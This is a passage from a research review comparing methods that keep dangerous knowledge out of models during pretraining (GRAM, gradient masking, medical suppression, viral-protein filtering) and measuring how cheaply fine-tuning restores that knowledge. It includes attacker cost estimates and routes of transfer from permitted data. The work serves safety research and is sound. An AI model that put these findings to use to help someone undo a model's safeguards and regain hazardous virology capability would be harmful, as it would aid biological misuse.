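No training method can remove what the general text teaches about a subject. On the children's stories, GRAM without any modules scored 0.61 for deadlines, 0.69 for aliens, 0.85 for cultural traditions and 0.90 for bygone eras. A filtered model that had never seen these topics scored 0.64, 0.69, 0.84 and 0.90. The close match suggests that the remaining knowledge came from the other stories, many of which presumably also involve old times or traditions. The cybersecurity score of 0.76 probably has the same cause, since the core trained on plenty of code.

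This limits what GRAM can show about dangerous biology. Developers label general biology as general text, so it stays in the core, along with whatever it teaches about virology. GRAM can control where a model stores text labeled as virology, but developers still have to decide where virology ends and ordinary biology begins.

In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how removing one subject affects neighbouring ones, which Roland and colleagues did not do for virology and the rest of biology. They removed biology from models with 254 million parameters and tested the models on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on those three subjects. The figures below show how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

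| | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures on general topics because the freed compute was used to train their models on more text about those topics. Selective Gradient Masking had a penalty of only 5% on general topics but 38% on the neighbouring sciences, so a test on general text alone would have missed most of the damage. The method removed more biology than either filter. It still offered the better trade-off, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the neighbouring sciences.

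The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of all the biology in its training data, before it matched an untreated model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered one needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

If training creates much of the mixing, further training might undo some of it in an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to try this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a designated set of experts, while training on general text updates only the original experts and runs without the designated set. The original experts should then gradually lose the hazardous knowledge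 because nothing reinforces it. But the method freezes the attention blocks and other shared weights, so any hazardous knowledge already stored there would remain after a developer deleted the designated experts.

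## Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining

GRAM trains a deletable part of the network on dual-use text. Glarou and Jaggi instead filter medical documents out of the training data, then periodically train the whole model to get worse at predicting them. They call this method DETER and compared it with document filtering, token filtering and RMU at four model sizes from 113 million to 1,030 million parameters. Among the models trained with DETER, the larger ones were harder to retrain on medicine and lost less knowledge of biology.

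### One step against medicine in every fifty

Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages, with biology as the closest retain domain. A classifier ranked the documents by how medical they were, and the researchers removed the top of the ranking, up to 20% of all tokens. In a test sample, this cut removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. For suppression, they used only the top 5% of tokens, where about 94% of the documents were medical. They were stricter because suppression trains the model against any harmless document that gets in.

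Training then alternates between two kinds of update. Leaving out the details of the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), they are

ordinary step: θ → θ − η · ∇L(filtered text)

suppression step: θ → θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

where θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, η is the learning rate and c is the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, which added about 2% to the compute. They set c to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

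The suppression step is gradient ascent, which tends to damage general abilities when developers apply it to a finished model. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps between suppression steps can repair that damage. At 521 million parameters, suppression during pretraining made medical knowledge 13.5 times as hard to relearn as filtering alone did. Gradient ascent on the finished model, using the same medical documents, made it only 1.06 times as hard.

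### The cost of relearning

The table shows how many tokens of PubMed papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The shares are those counts divided by the model's total pretraining tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Both RMU and suppression started from the filtered data or a model trained on it.

| | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
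|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, tokens | 0.13 million | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Token removal, tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| RMU, tokens | 0.17 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Suppression, tokens | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |
| Document filtering, share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.0027% | 0.0012% | 0.0005% |
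| RMU, share of pretraining | 0.0075% | 0.0038% | 0.0015% | 0.0007% |
| Suppression, share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.010% |

Suppression's token count rose fivefold, which corresponds to growth as model size to the power 0.76. Pretraining data grew in direct proportion to model size, so the count still fell overall as a share of that data, although the share rose between 224 and 521 million parameters. RMU's token count, like filtering's, barely changed, so its share fell about tenfold.

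The small declines in the number of tokens needed to undo filtering and RMU probably mean little. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so filtering's drop from 0.13 to 0.10 million is less than one step. Ratios to filtering's token count are imprecise for the same reason. At the largest model size, undoing suppression took 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, but undoing filtering took only two or three steps.

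Unlike Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi tuned RMU separately for each model size, and undoing it then consistently took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much training as undoing filtering. This somewhat supports the suspicion that fixed settings caused part of RMU's decline in the earlier study. But because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that were already filtered, undoing it was unlikely to take much less training than undoing filtering alone.

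Most of the growth in suppression's side effects came between 224 and 521 million parameters, where they more than tripled. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They averaged results over three seeds, but the seeds changed only the order of the PubMed papers. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was usually similar across seeds, with a few outliers. An unusual run at 521 million parameters could therefore distort the shape of the trend, but it is less likely to explain the whole increase, because the side effects were also large in the largest model.

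Larger models also went through more suppression steps, from about 140 for the smallest model to about 1,260 for the largest, with a batch of 327,680 tokens. Some of the larger models' extra resistance to relearning could come from this ninefold increase rather than from their size. One test at 113 million parameters counts against this explanation, because relearning became slightly easier when the model went through two and a half times as many steps, each less than half as strong. Nobody has repeated the test on a larger model.

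### What a model has relearned when it can predict medical papers

These measurements all count a model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered model on PubMed, but a model can do that without recovering much medical knowledge. When each model reached that match, Glarou and Jaggi also tested three of the sizes on medical exam and reference questions, measuring the loss on the correct answers. The figures below show how much higher each 521-million-parameter model's loss was than the unfiltered model's.

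| | Before fine-tuning | After matching on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up on PubMed but was no better at answering medical questions. The two smaller filtered models showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that the filtered model's loss on PubMed had been only 0.23 above the unfiltered model's, and it could close that gap partly by learning how research papers are written. Neither model had seen much research writing in its educational web pages.

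The small token counts in this section, and in Rathi and Radford's similar test, therefore measure how much training a model needs to predict medical papers. Relearning medicine probably takes more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is consistent with this. It reports that filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, judged by tests of proxy knowledge instead of loss on papers. Those models were also larger and the subject was different, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

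By this test, suppression left a model with more to relearn than document filtering, but its advantage over token removal was temporary. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models for 8 and 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but about as good as those trained with token removal. An attacker with a few hundred papers' worth of text could overcome most of the protection that suppression adds on PubMed. Models trained with every method in the study reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss.

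### Less damage to biology in larger models

The collateral damage also appears on exam questions, again measured as the rise in biology loss divided by the rise in medical loss. These ratios are calculated from Glarou and Jaggi's figures.

| | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, rise in medical loss | 3.94 | 4.19 | 4.79 | 4.09 |
| Suppression, rise in biology loss | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
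| Suppression, biology loss per unit of medical loss | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| RMU, rise in medical loss | 3.54 | 3.61 | 5.10 | 4.69 |
| RMU, rise in biology loss | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| RMU, biology loss per unit of medical loss | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

With suppression, the ratio fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model lost less biology, while both lost about the same amount of medical knowledge, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on how damage to biology grows as a model forgets more medicine. The ratios for RMU and document filtering show no clear trend.

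Filtering accounts for part of the damage in both halves of the table. Subtracting the filtered model's losses leaves what each method added:

| Extra biology loss per unit of extra medical loss | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

At the largest model size, filtering added 0.44 to the biology loss, and suppression added another 0.15. So most of the remaining damage came from leaving out documents, many of which weren't medical.

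This is the best evidence so far that medicine and biology can become easier to separate as models grow. It is also surprising, because there is no reason to expect extra width to reduce interference between closely related subjects. If separation depended only on model size, RMU should have improved too. The difference between the methods suggests that greater size makes the subjects easier to separate during training, but mostly doesn't help methods that edit the model afterward.

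The changes in settings make this less certain. Glarou and Jaggi reduced the strength of suppression from 5 to 3 at the largest size, so the last column reflects both a larger model and weaker suppression. The strength was constant across the first three sizes, where the figure fell from 0.26 to 0.15. For RMU, they chose the settings that made relearning hardest while keeping general performance acceptable. The weight on preserving other text fell from 125 in the smallest model to 1 in the largest. The trend might have been better if they had chosen the settings that damaged biology knowledge least.

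The size of the ratio also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on running text from papers and abstracts, suppression at 113 million parameters raised the loss slightly more on biology than on medicine, a ratio of about 1.1. In separate models trained with AdamW, a different optimiser from the one in the main runs, the ratio on running text was 1.0 at 113 million parameters and 0.25 at 224 million. The ratio fell with model size, as it did on exam questions, although suppression was stronger in the larger of these two models.

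Another problem with loss on running text is that a very high loss after suppression is a sign of training against medicine and a poor measure of how much medical knowledge is missing. Suppression raised the 521-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed by 11.1. A model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a total loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8. The suppressed model therefore did worse than random guessing, so it had learned to avoid the right word. Filtering, which keeps the model from learning from medical documents at all, raised this loss by only 0.23.

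Seemingly minor training choices can also change the damage to biology knowledge far more than model size does. Optimisers smooth each update using running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they let the two share averages in a 113-million-parameter model, biology loss rose by 25.6 rather than 0.57. Loss on general text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage. Sharing the averages also had no lasting benefit, since nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

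### When to start, and why size might matter

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. They took the idea from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who introduced refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text at different points in the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps the same and adjusted their strength so that each model's performance on general text fell by about the same amount.

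| | 113M | 224M | 521M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning cost compared with filtering, suppression from the start | 3.1 times | 4.1 times | 13.5 times |
| Relearning cost compared with filtering, suppression after 60% of training | 3.7 times | 6.8 times | 16.0 times |
| Rise in biology loss, suppression from the start | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Rise in biology loss, suppression after 60% of training | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

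Starting suppression late made medical knowledge harder to relearn at every model size but did more damage to biology knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes a better choice as models grow, because it protects other knowledge while giving up less resistance to relearning. The biology results support this conclusion. An early start reduced the damage by 14% at 113 million parameters, 24% at 224 million and 31% at 521 million. The evidence on resistance is weaker. An early start kept 83% of the late start's resistance at the smallest size, 60% at the middle size and 85% at the largest, so the largest model was barely better than the smallest.

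To explain the pattern, they conjecture that a model early in training has not yet developed separate representations for medicine and related subjects, so gradient ascent at that stage damages features that many subjects share. Larger models may develop separate representations earlier in training, which would allow suppression to begin sooner without damaging knowledge of biology. If this is right, entanglement is partly a temporary stage of training, and that stage takes up a smaller share of training in larger models.

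But "earlier" here means earlier as a share of training, and larger models see more text in the same share. Suppose every model needed 1 billion tokens to learn to tell medicine from biology. That would be 44% of pretraining at 113 million parameters, 10% at 521 million and 5% at 1,030 million. Larger models would then seem to separate the subjects earlier even if the number of parameters made no difference. If so, a small model trained on much more text should show the same benefit, and testing this would take fairly little compute.

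Some indirect evidence suggests that model size matters too. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They estimated how far each training example moved a model's weights towards their final values. Literature tended to have more influence early in training, and science and technology later. Several of these shifts came earlier in the larger models, which can't be explained by the amount of training text because it was the same for every model. However, the study compared broad domains and did not test whether a model represents medicine separately from biology.

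Rathi and Radford found that classifiers could pick out medical tokens almost as well in large filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but they examined only finished models, so this result doesn't settle the conjecture either. Testing it would mean training similar classifiers to tell medicine from biology at many points during pretraining, for each model size. Glarou and Jaggi leave this kind of analysis to future work.

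Suppression may also create some of the separation. Sam and colleagues found that the earlier they introduced their safety data, the more cleanly a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. The effect was clearest when they also tagged harmful text with a special token. They used only one model size, so their result can't show whether larger models respond more strongly.

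### Room to keep what suppression opposes

However, Glarou and Jaggi also raise the possibility that suppression merely hides medical knowledge in larger models. If medical text stays in the training data, ordinary training steps teach the model medicine while suppression steps oppose it. A small model may have to compromise between the two, but a larger one may have enough capacity to learn the medicine and also learn not to show it. Suppression would then look successful on a test but be easy to undo, much like unlearning applied to a finished model.

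Glarou and Jaggi tested suppression without filtering only at 113 million parameters. It made relearning harder but gave a worse trade-off with general performance than suppression combined with filtering. They think the medical passages that document filtering leaves in may matter more as models grow. Consistent with this, during the longer fine-tuning runs, the model trained with token removal caught up with the suppressed model on medical questions sooner at 1,030 million parameters than at 521 million.

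Even a good filter leaves enough medical text for this conflict to arise. If the classifier was as accurate on the whole corpus as it was in testing, the largest model trained on about 19 million tokens from medical documents that the filter missed, as well as on medical passages in other documents.

Medicine is also an unusually convenient subject to suppress because there is so much text about it. Glarou and Jaggi had about a billion tokens of strongly medical text for their largest model, and the suppression steps used roughly 400 million of them. There might be only a tiny fraction as much text on a narrow hazard, so a developer would have to repeat the same few documents or add text from neighbouring sciences. Repetition could teach the model to avoid those particular documents without affecting the rest of the subject, and the added text would train it against knowledge it is supposed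 to keep.

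## Removing viral proteins from protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Medicine is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but developers of biological models already filter viruses out of their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 protein models from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to test how well such filters work and how long their effects last.

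Protein models of every size were trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the effect of extra parameters can be separated from the effect of extra data. That wasn't possible in the medical experiments, where larger models were also trained on more text.

### What the models predict and what the filters removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 standard kinds of amino acid. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. During training, the model predicts hidden letters from the rest of the chain.

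The training data came from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and uses one protein to represent each group. Maiwald and colleagues built four filters, or tiers. Each tier removes everything the narrower tiers remove, plus additional proteins.

| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
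| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and close relatives of their proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives in tier 0 are non-viral proteins that match a viral one along most of its length and in at least 30% of its amino acids. Tier 0 removes more than four of them for every viral protein. They are the closest retain domain in this study because they come from ordinary organisms but resemble the proteins the developer wants to remove.

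The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models on three tests.

- **Language modelling.** The model predicts hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that no model saw in training. The result is a loss in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of ln(20), or about 3.0 nats.
- **Mutation effects.** The model predicts how changes to a protein affect the way it works, and the researchers compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. They used 217 sets of measurements, called assays, of which 31 concern viral proteins.
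- **Contacts.** A simple classifier reads the model's attention patterns and predicts which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

For the mutation test, the researchers hide one position and compute

score = ln(probability of the new amino acid) − ln(probability of the original)

If the model gives the original a probability of 40% and the replacement 2%, the score is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3.0, so the model predicts more harm from this change than from one that scores −1.0. The researchers then use Spearman correlation to measure how well the model's ranking of mutations matches the laboratory's. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

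### A gap that widens with the number of parameters

The table shows how much worse the filtered models were on viral proteins than unfiltered models of the same size.

| | 8M | 35M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in viral loss, tier 1 (nats) | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.125 | 0.173 |
| Further rise with tier 0 (nats) | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| Change in viral mutation correlation, tier 1 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.019 | −0.068 | −0.124 |

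Removing viral proteins raised the loss by more at each larger model size. The damage to predictions of mutation effects was statistically clear only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Contact prediction on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion. Since the amount of data was the same at every size, more parameters are enough to increase the effect of the removal.

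Longer training also widens the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the tier-0 model's disadvantage grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Over the last 50,000 steps, the unfiltered model's viral loss fell by 0.037 nats and the filtered model's by only 0.010. Compute-optimal training increases parameters and data together, so the larger model and the longer training should both widen the gap.

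The filtered models still improved at viral proteins as they grew. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the tier-1 filtered model, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral mutations, the tier-1 model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered model (96% to 103%).

Filtering did very little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. It changed the loss on these proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any size, and contact prediction for them improved slightly at three of the five sizes. At 3 billion parameters, the change in loss on non-viral proteins was less than 5% of the change on viral proteins. By comparison, when document filtering was applied to Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the increase in loss on biology was 35% of the increase on medicine.

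That comparison makes the protein filter look better than it should, because "non-viral" covers nearly all of life. Only about 4% of the non-viral proteins in the training data are close relatives of viral ones. If the test sample has the same mix, a rise of 0.1 nats on the relatives would raise the average by 0.004 nats, which is well within the range that Maiwald and colleagues observed. They do not report a separate score for the relatives, so we can't tell from the study how much tier 0 damages its closest retain domain.

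### How far one virus family drives the result

At 3 billion parameters, about 77.5% of the rise in loss on viral proteins came from Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, counting only families with at least 20 proteins in the test. Retroviruses made up only 2.9% of the viral proteins that the filter removed and 18% of those in the test. These figures imply that the loss rose by roughly 0.75 nats on retroviruses and 0.05 nats on all other viruses.

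The test also inflates the average rise in loss by over-representing virus families that infect humans, which account for 13% of the viral proteins removed but 43% of those tested. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.361 nats on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on government control lists, a group dominated by retroviruses. It rose by only 0.029 nats on proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses. Weighting each group by its share of the removed proteins would lower the average rise from 0.125 nats to at most about 0.07.

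The losses on mutation effects were also concentrated in retroviruses. The 3-billion-parameter model's correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus assays, and this is the only family where the researchers can be confident of any fall. The correlation fell by 0.294 on Flaviviridae, but there were only three assays and the interval includes zero. On nine assays from Orthomyxoviridae, the influenza family, it fell by 0.018. Without the retrovirus assays, the average fall would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124.

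This is probably because a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviruses, equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely amino acids. Its loss on the next best family was 1.64 nats, equivalent to choosing among about five. In general, filtering did the most damage to predictions for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best. ESM-2 models are fairly weak on viruses compared with other protein models, so filtering the data for a stronger design might reveal damage in families about which this one had learned little.

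Much of the widening gap could come from larger models learning a single family that the filter withheld well, so the study offers much weaker evidence about viruses in general. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between proteins and assays, not between training runs.

Narrower filters show more clearly how separate the families are. At 650 million parameters, removing only human-infecting families raised the average viral loss by 0.102 nats, while tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins and raised it by 0.161. The narrow filter raised loss mostly on the families it excluded. A developer could therefore remove some viruses without the model losing much knowledge of others, presumably because the models learn relatively little about one family from the rest.

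### What the relatives of viral proteins teach

Tier 1 removes all viral proteins but keeps their relatives, and tier 0 removes both. Comparing the two shows how much the relatives help a model with viruses absent from its training data.

The relatives helped larger models more. At 8 and 35 million parameters, their effect was too small to distinguish from zero. At 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, removing the relatives raised the viral loss by a further 0.012, 0.036 and 0.086 nats. These increases are 14%, 22% and 33% of tier 0's whole effect.

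The results on entanglement are mixed. Removing viral proteins from the training data did not measurably harm average performance on non-viral proteins at any model size. But keeping related non-viral proteins, as a narrower filter would, undid a greater share of the removal's effect in larger models. These models learned more about viral proteins from the related ones, as the argument about shared structure predicts.

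A stricter filter solved this problem with little harm to performance, at least on the broad non-viral test. The equivalent for text would be to remove much of the biology closely related to virology, which developers have more reason to keep. The measurement also depends on single training runs, and a difference of 0.086 nats could correspond to more or less compute depending on where it falls on the learning curve.

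### What recovery costs

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins, checking at intervals whether each had caught up with the unfiltered model of its size. The figures below show how much fine-tuning the tier-0 models needed to catch up on phages and unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The token counts come from the checkpoints between which each model caught up, and the shares are calculated from those counts.

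| | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in exaFLOPs | 0.29–0.44 | 4.1–4.6 | 14–24 |
| Fine-tuning tokens, in millions | 262–393 | 918–1,049 | 786–1,311 |
| Share of the 315 billion pretraining tokens | 0.08–0.12% | 0.29–0.33% | 0.25–0.42% |
| Share if pretraining had used 20 tokens per parameter | 9–13% | 7–8% | 1.3–2.2% |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first check, using less than 0.04 exaFLOPs of compute. Even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. This leaves out the cost of finding the proteins, but most of them are in public databases. At 650 million parameters, recovery also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused.

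The compute needed clearly rises with model size, since none of the intervals overlap. But a 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as a 650-million-parameter one, so compute would rise even if both needed the same number of tokens. The number of tokens needed also rises from 150 to 650 million parameters, by a factor of between 2.3 and 4. The 3-billion-parameter model may have needed fewer tokens than the 650-million-parameter one, the same number or more, because its interval contains the smaller model's whole interval. Its interval is so wide because the researchers scored it at only four checkpoints.

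The evidence that larger models need more tokens to recover is slightly better for mutation effects. The 650-million-parameter model recovered at some point between 131 and 262 million tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model between 262 and 393 million. At the 262-million-token checkpoint, the smaller model had recovered and the larger one had not. The larger model could have needed barely more tokens than the smaller one or about three times as many.

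Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because larger models learn more from each example. Larger models did improve more over the same number of fine-tuning steps, but they needed more tokens to recover. The researchers attribute this to a bigger gap to close, which more than cancels out the faster learning. Their figures support this well up to 650 million parameters but leave it uncertain beyond that.

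The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, though. At 650 million parameters, the human-infecting group had by far the largest gap, yet it recovered by the first check, within 131 million tokens. Phages and unclassified viruses had a much smaller gap and took at least seven times as many tokens to recover. The variety of the removed proteins may matter more. Retroviruses are one family, which a model can perhaps relearn from a few thousand similar examples, while phages and unclassified viruses make up about 70% of the removed proteins and may have less in common.

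This also means the headline compute figures are for phages, the least worrying group. At 650 million parameters, recovering the pathogens on government control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, around a third of the compute needed for phages. Influenza A, like the human-infecting group, had recovered by the first check.

### Why the relearning trends seemed to conflict

Maiwald and colleagues note that recovery took a growing share of pretraining tokens as their models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found a falling share in medical text. Much of this difference arises because every protein model was pretrained on 315 billion tokens, while larger medical models were pretrained on more tokens than smaller ones, which lowers their share.

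The last two rows of the table above show this using the same fine-tuning token counts. The fine-tuning needed for recovery rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3% as a share of the actual training data, but falls from about 11% to under 2% as a share of 20 tokens per parameter.

The last row is only a calculation, because protein models trained so little would have differed from the ones tested. The gap at 650 million parameters grew throughout training, so a model stopped early would probably have had less to relearn. Maiwald and colleagues began every recovery run from a fully trained model, so their results don't show how the amount of training needed to relearn depends on the length of pretraining.

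A fairer comparison is with the token counts that Glarou and Jaggi reported for filtered medical models, which changed little with model size. The protein models' counts rose more steeply, at least up to 650 million parameters. None of these counts is evidence that a larger model is much easier to retrain, and the compute needed rose with size in every case.

Some disagreement remains about how fast the token count grows, but the experiments tested the attacked models on different tasks. The medical models could succeed partly by learning the style of research papers. The protein models had to predict the kind of data that the filter had removed, and proteins have no equivalent of academic prose to learn first. The protein models had also received far more pretraining, about 105 tokens per parameter at 3 billion parameters and about 2,100 at 150 million.

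### What models can infer from permitted proteins

An attacker with no viral data might still teach a filtered model about viruses by training it on related tasks. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with their 3-billion-parameter tier-0 model. They fine-tuned it to rank mutations as laboratory experiments did, using measurements from 122 non-viral assays, and then evaluated it on 18 viral assays. In a second version of the experiment, they added 13 other viral assays to the training set. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model the same way in both versions.

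| Correlation on viral mutations | Before | After non-viral assays | After both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Unfiltered model | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

(The unfiltered scores follow from the filtered model's scores and the reported gaps.)

Training on permitted data raised the filtered model's correlation by 0.073, which was 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving a gap of 0.091. The gap between the two models therefore shrank by only about a fifth.

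The 63% figure matters if some fixed level of ability is dangerous, because the filtered model got most of the way to that level without any viral data. The remaining gap is a better measure of how much of the missing knowledge the model regained, because much of the improvement probably came from learning to turn existing knowledge into good predictions of laboratory results, which helped both models.

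The result also held on a second benchmark, EVEREST, though more weakly. On 16 viral assays whose proteins had no close match among the fine-tuning proteins, training on non-viral assays closed 33% of the original gap. The gap between the filtered model and an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning shrank from 0.154 to 0.123, again by about a fifth.

At 650 million and 3 billion parameters, filtering did less damage to predictions of stability (whether a mutated protein holds its shape) than to predictions of fitness (how well it does its job). Non-viral proteins should teach a model more about stability, which depends largely on physics that all proteins share, while a viral protein's job may have no counterpart among them. The pattern resembles Allen-Zhu's distinction between facts a model has to store and facts it can derive, but it is based on as few as five or six viral stability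 assays per benchmark.

It is also unclear how much of the transfer, if any, involves general principles. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* notes that these models train on such a broad sample of known proteins that researchers struggle to build truly independent tests. Tier 0 removes close relatives of viral proteins but leaves more distant ones, and the model may have used their faint resemblance to viral proteins. That would still help an attacker, but it would depend more on what the filter left in the data than on the model's ability to reason.

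Maiwald and colleagues ran this experiment at only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models infer more about viruses from permitted measurements. Larger models did benefit more from related proteins during pretraining, which is some reason to expect that they would.

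## Rebuilding removed knowledge from general science

Maiwald and colleagues improved a filtered protein model's predictions about viruses by training it on measurements of non-viral proteins. A language model might go further and infer a removed subject from the science that remains. If capable models can do this, better filters won't be enough, because some of the knowledge developers want to remove follows from the knowledge they want to keep.

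### The argument from first principles

Kyle O'Brien led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. He has since become less optimistic about the method, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He mainly worries that users can fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt.

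A commenter replying to O'Brien argued that a filtered model could reconstruct removed knowledge even if nobody has the missing material. The model still knows general physics and chemistry, so if it reasons well enough, it could work out how to achieve a goal that a user describes without naming the removed subject. The commenter argued that the model would use the same circuits for this as for other useful tasks. To prevent reconstruction, a developer would therefore have to remove physics and chemistry altogether or severely weaken the model's ability to reason.

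The commenter conceded that language models might never manage this, because it resembles innovation, which they had been bad at so far. Another was more confident, arguing that a truly general intelligence that knew plenty of chemistry or biology would easily work out how to make weapons, so a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart.

History offers some support for the idea that a model could rebuild removed knowledge from general science, since every piece of dangerous knowledge was first worked out by people who hadn't read it. But those people usually had laboratories and could work by trial and error. Their success shows that science and experiments together are enough to produce the knowledge, not that science alone is enough.

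The argument also leaves out the possibility that a developer could try to stop a model from reasoning about one subject without weakening its reasoning about others. O'Brien thinks a robust solution would have to prevent the model from both learning the target knowledge and reasoning about it in context, and that this needs new science more than scaling up known techniques. Derivations from first principles would be especially hard to block, because the early steps may look like ordinary chemistry.

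### What theory can supply

How far a model could get depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Suppose a developer removed every page about satellites but kept the rest of physics. Some satellites circle the Earth exactly once per rotation, so they stay above the same spot. A model could work out how far they are from the Earth's centre by setting the pull of gravity equal to the force that a circular orbit requires:

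r = (G × M × T² ÷ 4π²)^(1/3)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and T is the time the Earth takes to rotate once. The answer is about 42,000 km. If the filter had also removed the Earth's mass, the model could still get G × M by multiplying surface gravity by the square of the Earth's radius. Removing a measured value achieves little when the model can calculate it from values that remain.

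Theory can't be used to work out who built a particular satellite. It gives only a rough idea of how an adhesive ages in orbit, which engineers find out by testing, and it is little help with the practical skill of assembling delicate parts. Biology also depends heavily on measurement, so general knowledge of how proteins work may not be enough to work out what a particular protein does.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an answer requires n steps of reasoning, each correct with probability p, and k missing details, each of which the model guesses correctly with probability q. If these are all independent,

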